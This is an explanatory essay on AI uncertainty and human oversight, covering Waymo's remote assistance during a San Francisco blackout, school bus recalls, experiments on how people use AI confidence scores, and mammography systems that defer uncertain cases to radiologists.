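A shortage of workers may not fully explain what happened in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if every crossing had required a 30-second answer, the answers would have taken 58 hours of work, or about 10 workers for six hours. If Waymo had roughly as many workers in December as in February, the requests must have bunched together, the answers must have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or few of the workers could take this kind of request. Stuck cars may also have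 asked more than once.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that sorting and assigning requests badly could create longer delays than the staff shortage alone would cause. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. When this happens, answering the car at the back of the line first achieves nothing, so workers need to know which car to release.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in questions about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. This is sensible, because knowing that the power is out can answer hundreds of separate questions. A single car may be unable to tell a power cut from a signal it has failed to read, but fifty cars reporting dark signals in one district are strong evidence of a power cut. But a mistake in the marked region would affect every car in it, for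 example if the lights came back on in some streets before Waymo updated the map.

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when it first deployed its cars. With a small fleet, unnecessary questions did little harm. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars. Keeping rules of this kind would be much riskier with a fleet that large.

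The cars also needed a better way to wait for help. A Level 4 car is supposed to reach a safe state without human help. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if nobody answers, its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, another robotaxi company, said it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of robotaxis available. A citywide blackout would test both approaches much harder than normal traffic does, particularly if there were nowhere to pull over.

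### School buses and cars that did not ask

Waymo's cars asked for help too often during the power cut, but in many of their school bus violations they seem not to have asked when they should have.

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. According to the agency, the car in the incident that prompted the investigation stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off.

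Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. After that, when a car had correctly yielded to a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

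In this explanation, the software reached a definite but wrong conclusion, much as Uber's planner did in Tempe, so nothing triggered a request for remote assistance. More workers or faster answers would not have helped. The software needed to treat the conflict between "stay stopped for the bus" and "get out of its way" as a sign that something was wrong.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, in December. It reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. NHTSA asked in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what role remote assistance plays around stopped buses, and what criteria the software or a worker uses to decide that a car may proceed. The Austin schools had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo declined, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query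 for school bus* (2026).

### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, after the fix, an empty Waymo car in Austin did flag its uncertainty. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the NTSB's preliminary account. On a clear morning, a school bus had stopped on the other side of the road with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

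Asking for help made things worse here, because the car would have obeyed the law if it had waited. Markey's office questions whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the worker was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and a typical delay of 150 milliseconds is tiny compared with the time a bus spends loading. The NTSB has not yet established the cause, which could be a poor view of the bus, a badly designed screen or carelessness.

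Markey's office makes a stronger point when it says that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a proposed path against its sensors and refuse it if a cyclist is approaching. It is much harder for the car to check the answer to a factual question that it asked because its sensors left it unsure.

The car could still weigh the answer against its own estimate instead of simply accepting it. As an illustration, suppose that the car puts the chance of active signals at 80%, and that workers get this question wrong 2% of the time. After a "No",

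chance that the signals are active = (0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98) = 7.5%

With the 100-to-1 losses from the fog example, the car should wait whenever the chance exceeds about 1%. It should therefore stay where it is and ask a second worker. If that worker also answers "No", the chance falls to about 0.2% and the car can go. This assumes the workers make mistakes independently. If both are looking at the same unclear image, the second answer lowers the chance by less.

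Waymo told Markey that it immediately withdraws a worker's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. This may keep that worker from repeating the error, but it would not fix a confusing display or give the next worker a better view.

### Whether the recall worked

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's fix was adequate. Claims Journal reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

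Most incidents could have come after the fix even if it worked fairly well, because the period after it was much longer. In an invented example with 20 violations in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, 60% came after the fix, although the monthly rate fell from 10 to 3. A fair comparison would also need to count how often the cars encountered stopped buses. In December 2025, NHTSA requested that count for each car.

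The fix may also have corrected the fault described in the recall without addressing other causes. In the January case, the car drove on because of a worker's answer, so changing how the software yields to priority vehicles might not have prevented it. The NTSB is also investigating a violation in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, Wilson reported. This is encouraging, although citations cover only violations that someone noticed and pursued.

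### The safety record

Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. The company told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. This is Waymo's own comparison, but the difference is large. The record also includes the effects of remote workers' answers during those miles, including any wrong ones. Waymo told Insurance Journal (2026) that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, so the known violations are probably a small share of all such encounters.

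A crash rate does not include the delay when an ambulance waits 40 minutes behind a stationary robotaxi, or the risk that a child might have stepped out in front of one. It also averages over mostly ordinary days, so it can hide poor performance on unusual ones.

The testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025, visited a facility for several days, and confirmed that Waymo followed an industry standard for training and daily practice. Waymo (2025) announced the result in November, a month before the power cut. A visit on ordinary days is unlikely to reveal how the system copes when hundreds of cars request help at once. The error rate and response times during the busiest hours would be more informative. Waymo tracks its workers' correctness and handling time but has published neither figure.

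## Experiments with confidence scores in AI advice

Most decision aids give a person an answer, often with a confidence score, and the person decides whether to follow it, unlike Waymo's requests for help, which a person answers. Researchers have tested decision aids of this kind on income predictions, photographs, logic puzzles and loan applications. They hope that people will follow the software when its confidence is high and use their own judgement when it is low. People do roughly that, but their decisions don't always improve.

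### Why better-placed reliance may not improve decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight details about each person, such as age and occupation. They first practised on 20 people, learning the right answer each time. For the next 40, they made a prediction, saw some information about the AI and then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Half of the workers saw a well-calibrated confidence score, given as a frequency such as 8 times out of 10.

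Workers who saw no confidence score switched to the AI's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Workers who saw a score switched more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared even in groups that had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction. In Lee and See's terms, the scores increased the resolution of the workers' trust. But the workers' final predictions were not significantly more accurate.

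The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI was also more accurate than the workers at every level of confidence, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. Workers who responded to a low score by relying on their own judgement would therefore be doing so in the cases where it was weakest.

To see how this works, suppose that half of the cases are easy and half are hard.

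| Who decides | Easy cases right (%) | Hard cases right (%) | All cases right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 95 | 65 | 80 |
| The person | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| The AI on easy cases, the person on hard ones | 95 | 60 | 77.5 |

A person who takes over whenever the AI is unsure does worse than one who always follows it, if the person is less accurate than the AI on those cases. If the person were right in 75% of the hard cases, taking over would raise total accuracy from 80% to 85%, even though the person's own overall accuracy would be only 77.5%. Taking over helps when the person has complementary skill, meaning they are better than the AI on a group of cases that the confidence score can identify.

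Real people change their behaviour less neatly. Suppose that the person in the table follows the AI in half of their disagreements without a score. With one, the person follows it in 70% of disagreements on easy cases and 30% on hard ones. If each question has two possible answers and the two make mistakes independently, then

share of easy cases right = 0.80 + 0.15 × share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI

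share of hard cases right = 0.60 + 0.05 × share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI

The score raises overall accuracy from 75% to 76%. An experiment with 72 people could easily detect the change in behaviour but miss the one-point gain in accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage over the AI. They trained a second AI without marital status, the most important detail, and told the workers that they had information the AI lacked. This made no significant difference to how much the workers relied on the AI, which was reasonable because the second AI was only one percentage point less accurate on test data than the first. The other details apparently made up for nearly all of the missing information. An extra fact helps a person correct an AI's mistakes only if the AI can't infer that fact from its other data.

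People can also fail to use good advice because they are too sure of themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. Explanations of the answers did not help. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer cut the odds of adopting a conflicting one from the AI by about 42%. Relying on confidence in this way makes sense only if it reflects how often people are right.

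### Scores that are too high or too low

Zhang's confidence scores were accurate, but many real AI systems' scores aren't. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, each with 126 people. Participants guessed whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI's accuracy was always 70%, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

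In the first experiment, people practised on ten photographs without learning the right answers. In the second, they received feedback during practice, and the researchers told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Everyone then judged 30 more photographs without feedback.

| AI's average confidence | Adoption rate, not told / told (%) | Gain in accuracy, not told / told (percentage points) |
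|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40 / 45 | 6.5 / 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57 / 59 | 11.9 / 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 70 / 46 | 7.2 / 8.0 |

Only 29% of people recognised that the underconfident AI was underconfident without being told, and only 26% recognised that the overconfident AI was overconfident. Most assumed the AI's confidence scores were accurate, so they followed the overconfident AI too often and the underconfident one too rarely. Both errors lowered their accuracy by about five points.

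Telling people about the problem raised the share who recognized it to about three quarters but barely improved their decisions. Those with the overconfident AI now followed it less than other people followed an equally accurate, calibrated AI. They accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. They also rated the AI's predictions as less accurate, although only its confidence scores were wrong. They could have subtracted ten points from each score, but they seem to have trusted the whole system less instead.

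People averaged 65% on these photographs without help. By a rough calculation, the calibrated AI raised that to about 77%, which is better than either could do alone. People and the AI presumably failed on different photographs, so the confidence score could help people combine their own skill with the AI's.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a scripted AI that was right on ten of them. The AI expressed its confidence in words, as high, medium or low. They called a case "calibrated" if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" if it was the other way round. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points in the calibrated cases and by 2 in the miscalibrated ones.

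The size of the difference depends heavily on these definitions. Calibration describes how often a system is right over many answers, so a single answer can't be calibrated. In effect, the researchers compared cases where following the label was bound to help with cases where it was bound to hurt. Eight puzzles were of the first kind and seven of the second, so overall the labels were almost useless for judging whether the AI was right. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same advice, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

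The experiment is better evidence of how strongly people respond to confidence labels. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the researchers' index of rejecting correct advice was 0.53 when the AI's confidence was high and 5.96 when it was low. Participants also rated confident advice as more useful (2.48 out of 4 against 1.87). Whether the confidence was justified made little difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09).

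### Why calibration can seem to make no difference

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 people forecasts of rain and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people played loan officers. Each person judged 20 cases and learned their outcomes. Calibrating the software cut its calibration error from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loans. Yet people didn't trust the calibrated version more than the uncalibrated one, and their actions didn't follow its probabilities more closely.

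This does not necessarily contradict Li's results, because the two studies measured different things. Nizri and colleagues calculated the correlation between the displayed confidence score and what people did. Someone who takes every score at face value will follow a wrong one as closely as a right one. The correlation therefore does not measure the harm from wrong scores, which appears in the outcomes of people's decisions.

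The researchers did find a way to raise the correlation. Prospect theory, a model of choice from behavioural economics, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. For a stated probability p,

perceived probability = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a value from a survey of Americans, 90% feels like 79% and 10% feels like 17%. The researchers reversed the formula, so that the software showed 90% when its calibrated estimate was 79%. People's actions then followed the numbers more closely in both tasks, though their stated trust did not change. Part of the increase may be statistical, because making the numbers more extreme spreads them out, which tends to raise a correlation.

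Exaggeration can also improve decisions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to perform better with skewed scores than with calibrated ones. The worked example suggests why, since the person in it reaches 75% by following the AI in half of their disagreements and would reach 80% by always following it, so any push towards the AI helps. The same push would harm someone who is better than the AI on hard cases. Exaggeration also makes the score false, and Li and colleagues warn that a company could use inflated confidence to steer people into choices against their own interests.

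### Learning to correct a biased score

People may not need accurate confidence scores if they can learn how a particular system exaggerates. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw the AI's answer for which colour had the most dots and its confidence score, and judged whether the answer was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help. Participants found out immediately whether they had judged correctly.

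| AI's confidence | Judgements right, first 10 rounds (%) | Judgements right, last 10 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not distorted | 62 | 86 |
| Too high | 55 | 87 |
| Too low | 62 | 88 |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42 | 69 |

People with the overconfident AI started with accuracy close to chance and ended as accurate as those whose AI had undistorted scores. Reversed scores were much harder to learn to use. In that group, 44% of people never did, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

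Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two numbers, b for baseline trust and w for sensitivity to the score. If the AI states confidence c, a person believes it is right with probability v, where

ln(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c ÷ (1 − c))

After each round, both numbers change in proportion to the person's surprise. If someone gave the AI a 70% chance of being right and it was wrong, baseline trust, b, falls by 0.7 times a learning rate. In the overconfident group, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity to the AI's scores rose from roughly 0.6 to 2.8. With these values, people at first took a stated confidence of 60% to mean the AI had about a 70% chance of being right, but by the end they took it to mean about 32%.

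The experiment was unusually favourable to learning. Even the distorted scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.998, calculated from the published settings. Some of the driving models that Mammen and colleagues tested had AUROCs close to 0.5. Feedback can teach people to correct for bias in a score, but it can't help them use a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Feedback is also slower in real work. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The participants also had no evidence of their own about the dots, so they never had to weigh the AI's judgement against theirs.

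### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

Complementary skill often comes from private information, such as a doctor's knowledge of a patient. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) gives a general proof that even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can mislead people who have such information.

An AI reads chest scans and gives the chance of cancer. The doctor also knows the patient's family history and forms an opinion before seeing the AI's score. In each row of the table, the doctor suspects cancer in half of the patients.

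| Scan | AI's score (%) | Cancer when the doctor suspects it (%) | Cancer when the doctor doesn't (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint mark | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| Clear shadow | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 70 and 10 average 40. When the mark is faint, the doctor's suspicion comes from the family history, which the AI lacks. When the shadow is clear, the suspicion comes from the shadow, which the AI has already taken into account.

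Suppose a biopsy is worthwhile only if the chance of cancer is above 65%. Suppose also that, among the patients a doctor suspects of having cancer, the chance is above 65% for those with a score of 40% and below it for those with a score of 60%. The best rule is then to biopsy only the first group, but a doctor who takes a higher score to mean that cancer is more likely would never follow it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that there are infinitely many such situations, in which everyone who reads the scores this way misses the best decisions.

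Their remedy is a property called human-alignment. A score has this property if the outcome never becomes less likely as the AI's confidence and the person's confidence rise. At least one of the best possible decision rules then treats higher confidence as stronger evidence. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would show 60% for a clear shadow whatever the doctor thinks, but for a faint mark it would show 70% if the doctor suspects cancer and 10% if not. The software has to record the doctor's opinion before it shows a score, and the developer needs enough past outcomes for each level of confidence.

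The proof does not show how often misaligned scores cause trouble in practice. To find out, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran a card game with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In each round, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. The player then saw the AI's probability of red and could change the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups, but the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. In the worst-aligned group, players tended to see too many red cards when the pile held fewer red cards than the AI's score suggested.

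Some players first guessed the less likely colour. They switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two well-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group. But the groups had also seen different samples of cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A better-controlled test kept the biased samples and recalibrated the AI's scores using other players' confidence. This improved choices by only about 2 points, but it removed just under half of the largest alignment error, so a more thorough correction might achieve more.

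Alignment might also make an AI easier to learn from. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, studied regret, the total benefit that a learner loses by not knowing the best rule from the start. With H levels of human confidence, B levels of AI confidence and T decisions, they proved that

regret without alignment can be at least proportional to √(H × B × T)

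regret with perfect alignment can be kept to about √(H × T × log T)

Without alignment, the learner has to find out what to do for every combination of the person's confidence and the AI's, which means 40 combinations if there are four human levels and ten AI levels. With alignment, the learner only needs to find four cut-offs, one for each level of the person's confidence.

The researchers then ran learning algorithms on records from the card game and from an earlier study of 471 people. Algorithms that relied on the assumption that a higher score meant a likelier outcome learned faster in every group and task except predicting incomes from census data, a task much like Zhang's. In the income task, a higher AI score did not reliably mean a likelier outcome. It is still unclear whether people would also learn faster, because these results concern algorithms. Nalisnick and colleagues show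 that private information also causes problems for automatic deferral, because software can't determine when a person knows better if it can't observe what the person knows.

### Numbers, words and hedges

The wording of a confidence score can matter as well as its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used frequencies because earlier research suggested that people understand them better than probabilities. Fregosi and colleagues used words because people interpret the same percentage differently. They point out that 75% counted as high confidence in one study and medium in another. People can still disagree about what "high" means, and the disagreement is harder to see because nobody can check whether advice labelled "high" was right as often as it should have been.

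The best comparisons of numeric and verbal uncertainty come from research on public statistics, not AI. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* pooled four experiments. A verbal statement of uncertainty made figures seem more uncertain by 0.88 standard deviations, about twice the effect of a numeric range (0.43). The range lowered trust in the figures only slightly, by 0.15. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested ranges on 10,519 people using COVID-19 figures. A range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. According to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, telling people only that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both the number and its source.

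More detail about uncertainty is not always better, but the evidence on how much to give is limited. For *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students AI diagnoses with no, moderate or extensive information about uncertainty. They conclude that a moderate amount best supports appropriate reliance. However, both amounts improved the two factors linked to appropriate reliance, people's understanding of the AI and their mental load. The extensive version fell short only on how transparent the AI seemed, which was not linked to appropriate reliance. The results therefore give little reason to prefer moderate over extensive detail.

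Language models can express doubt in ordinary sentences, for example by starting an answer with "I'm not certain, but". Li and colleagues point out that their results for percentages may not apply to doubt expressed this way. They add that some language models give wrong answers with great confidence.

Hedges, like confidence scores, need to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and hedges on 12 of those and on 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Its hedged answers are right half of the time and its unhedged answers 89% of the time (68 of 76), so a reader knows which to check. If the model hedges on everything, the hedges no longer show the reader which answers to check. If the findings on vague statements carry over from statistics to AI, the reader will also trust the model less. Developers could measure and publish how often answers with a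 given phrase, such as "probably", turn out to be right, which would give the phrase a meaning that people could check.

### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Together they did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor in which AI agents find and add new experiments, puts the average loss at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The two intervals overlap, so the loss may not have grown. If it has, better AI could be the reason, since people now lose more accuracy when they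 overrule it.

Advice can help a person even when the two together do worse than the better of them alone. In the worked example, the person improves from 70% alone to 76% with the AI and its scores, but the result still counts as a failure by this standard because the AI alone reaches 80%. The standard matters to an organisation that could let the AI decide by itself, but less where the law or the stakes require a person to decide. Experiments like Zhang's also take their test cases from the same data as the AI's training cases, so they may understate what people contribute when conditions change and the AI becomes less accurate.

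The average result may be poor partly because few experiments let people learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro's review and found that only ten told participants the right answers as they went along. With this feedback, human–AI combinations performed on average 0.12 standard deviations better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Without it, they performed 0.17 worse. The difference was not quite conclusive, and none of the studies had deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result. Still, it fits what Li and Steyvers found. Berger and colleagues also note that in Vaccaro's analysis, showing the AI's confidence did not by itself make combinations better than the best individual.

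Communicating uncertainty has no clear average effect on trust either. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 experiments on communicating uncertainty in general, not only by AI. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the 28 experiments individually showed no effect. The result was the same in the seven studies without major design flaws. This is moderately reassuring for developers who fear that admitting doubt will drive people away, although most of the studies used invented sources.

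Uncertainty information can be useful even if it doesn't change trust, because trust in a source is one overall attitude, while reliance can vary from case to case. Without scores, for example, the person who is right in 75% of hard cases follows the AI in half of their disagreements, whether the case is easy or hard. With scores, the person follows it in 70% of disagreements on easy cases and 30% on hard ones. Easy and hard cases each make up half of the total, and the share of correct decisions rises from 78.8% to 81.3%. The person could still truthfully report the same trust in the AI before and after.

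## Breast screening in which AI decides only when it is confident

A confidence score helps only if the person who sees it responds well, and the experiments on AI advice found that many people don't. Software can instead use the score to decide who handles each case. Researchers have tested this on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer.

Much of Europe uses double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and a third reader or a meeting settles disagreements. If the exam still looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Fewer than 1 exam in 100 leads to a cancer diagnosis, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images. Many programmes are also short of radiologists.

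### The Dutch hybrid strategy

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center published *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* in the journal Radiology in August 2025. They used 41,469 past exams of 15,522 women in Utrecht, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. The exams included 332 cancers that screening had found and 34 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. The researchers set their thresholds using data from half of the women and tested those thresholds on the other half.

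The AI model finds suspicious regions, estimates how likely each is to be malignant, and gives the exam a score from 1 to 100. It also produces an uncertainty estimate. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the exam as usual, whatever its score. Otherwise the AI decides alone, recalling the woman if the score is above a second threshold and clearing her if it is not.

*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* compares eight measures of uncertainty. Some used Monte Carlo dropout and others only the model's probability output. The best was the entropy of the mean probability for the most suspicious region. This entropy is highest when the mean probability is 50%. In the published examples, an exam with an uncertainty of 0.57 counted as certain and one with 0.86 as uncertain. If the threshold were 0.70, the AI would decide alone whenever the mean probability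 was below about 19% or above about 81%.

| | Double reading | Hybrid | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read (%) | 100 | 61.9 | 0 |
| Recalls per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 | 52.8 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 | Similar, by design |

The hybrid reduced reading by 38% with almost no change in recalls or cancers found. The difference of 0.1 cancers per 1,000 is about two cancers in the test half, too few to tell a small loss in detection from chance.

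The strategy worked because the radiologists' skill complemented the AI's. On exams where the AI was uncertain, the radiologists found more cancers than it did at the same rate of false alarms. On exams where it was certain, the AI found 85.4% of cancers and double reading found 88.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Zhang's income experiment, by contrast, people did worse than the AI even on the cases where it was unsure.

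In a simpler hybrid that ignored uncertainty, the AI cleared the lowest-scoring exams and radiologists read the rest, but they had to read 91.1% of exams to match double reading. This comparison probably overstates the value of the uncertainty estimate, because the full strategy also let the AI recall women. It could therefore catch cancers the radiologists had missed, which could make up for its own misses. In the simpler hybrid the AI could only clear exams, so nothing offset the cancers it missed.

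### CoDoC: learning when to defer

CoDoC, a system from Google, learns from past cases where clinicians do better than the AI, and defers to them only in those situations. Rules based on uncertainty alone leave out the human reader's skill, as does selective prediction, which is based only on the model's errors. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how CoDoC works. Nature Medicine published a later version of the paper in 2023.

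CoDoC learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. Once in use, it needs only the confidence score. A hospital can therefore add it to a commercial model without changing that model. Regulators may not allow such changes.

For each range of scores, CoDoC works out whether clinicians or the AI did better. Where the AI would clear an exam, the two differ only if the clinician would recall the woman. In simplified form, the rule is then

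defer if weight × cancers that clinicians caught > healthy women whom clinicians recalled

The weight is the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed cancer. Suppose it is 100, and that among past exams with scores near 0.30, all of which the AI would clear, clinicians recalled 6 women with cancer and 400 without. Deferring to clinicians is worthwhile because the 6 cancers count as much as 600 false alarms, which is more than 400. If clinicians recalled 1 woman with cancer and 250 without near a score of 0.05, CoDoC should accept the AI's answer, because 100 is less than 250. Where the AI would recall the woman, deferring is worthwhile if the number of healthy women clinicians cleared is more than 100 times the number of cancers they missed.

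A narrow range of scores may contain only a few cancers, so CoDoC smooths the past cases into curves before comparing them. The smoothing made little difference with large datasets but improved results with small ones.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. With double reading for the exams it deferred, CoDoC cut recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 compared with double reading every exam, while finding as many cancers. Human reads per exam fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but the published specificities (96.1% and 96.9%) imply about 20%. In an American dataset, where one radiologist reads each exam, CoDoC cut recalls from 159 to 88 per 1,000, though the test included only about 30 cancers.

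Deferral did not always help. In Bangladesh, the researchers used chest X-rays to choose who should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems but not the two most accurate. To find out whether any rule based on confidence could have done better, they gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and letting it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. It still barely beat the AI alone. For those two systems, radiologists had too little to add at any level of confidence. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before adopting a deferral system.

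*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds a third option to this approach. The AI can decide alone, defer to an unaided expert, or defer to an expert who also sees the AI's output.

### Tests in working clinics

Testing the AI on old exams leaves a gap in the evidence. If the AI would have recalled a woman whom the radiologists cleared, she never had the further tests that would have shown who was right. Follow-up reveals some of the cancers the radiologists missed, but only years later.

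Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated an AI that deferred to a radiologist on some German exams. The AI gave each exam a single score and decided those that scored below a lower threshold or above an upper one. The radiologist decided the rest. Compared with a single radiologist working alone, this raised sensitivity (the share of cancers found) by 2.6 percentage points and specificity (the share of healthy women cleared) by 1.0.

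German clinics then used a product based on this method. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software labelled exams "normal" when it was confident and gave no label when it was unsure. If a radiologist cleared an exam that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted a second look. Radiologists still read every exam, so the study tested labels based on confidence rather than decisions by AI alone.

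With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. These figures depend on a large statistical correction, because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it for the "normal" exams and then switched to another viewer for the rest. Before the correction, the AI group had more recalls than the control group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). Eisemann and colleagues checked the correction in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial would not have required the correction.

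They also calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared the "normal" exams by itself. Radiologists would have read 57% fewer exams, and the cancer detection rate would still have been 17% higher than in the control group. Reading time would have fallen by less, about 43%, because "normal" exams took 39 seconds on average and the others took 67. The 38% saving in the Dutch study may also be smaller in terms of reading time, which Verboom and colleagues did not measure.

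Two other prospective studies sorted exams by cancer risk instead of uncertainty. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or double reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read each low-risk exam and two read each high-risk one, which cut reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. In a Spanish study, the AI cleared low-risk exams without a human reading, so radiologists read only about a third of the exams. They found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

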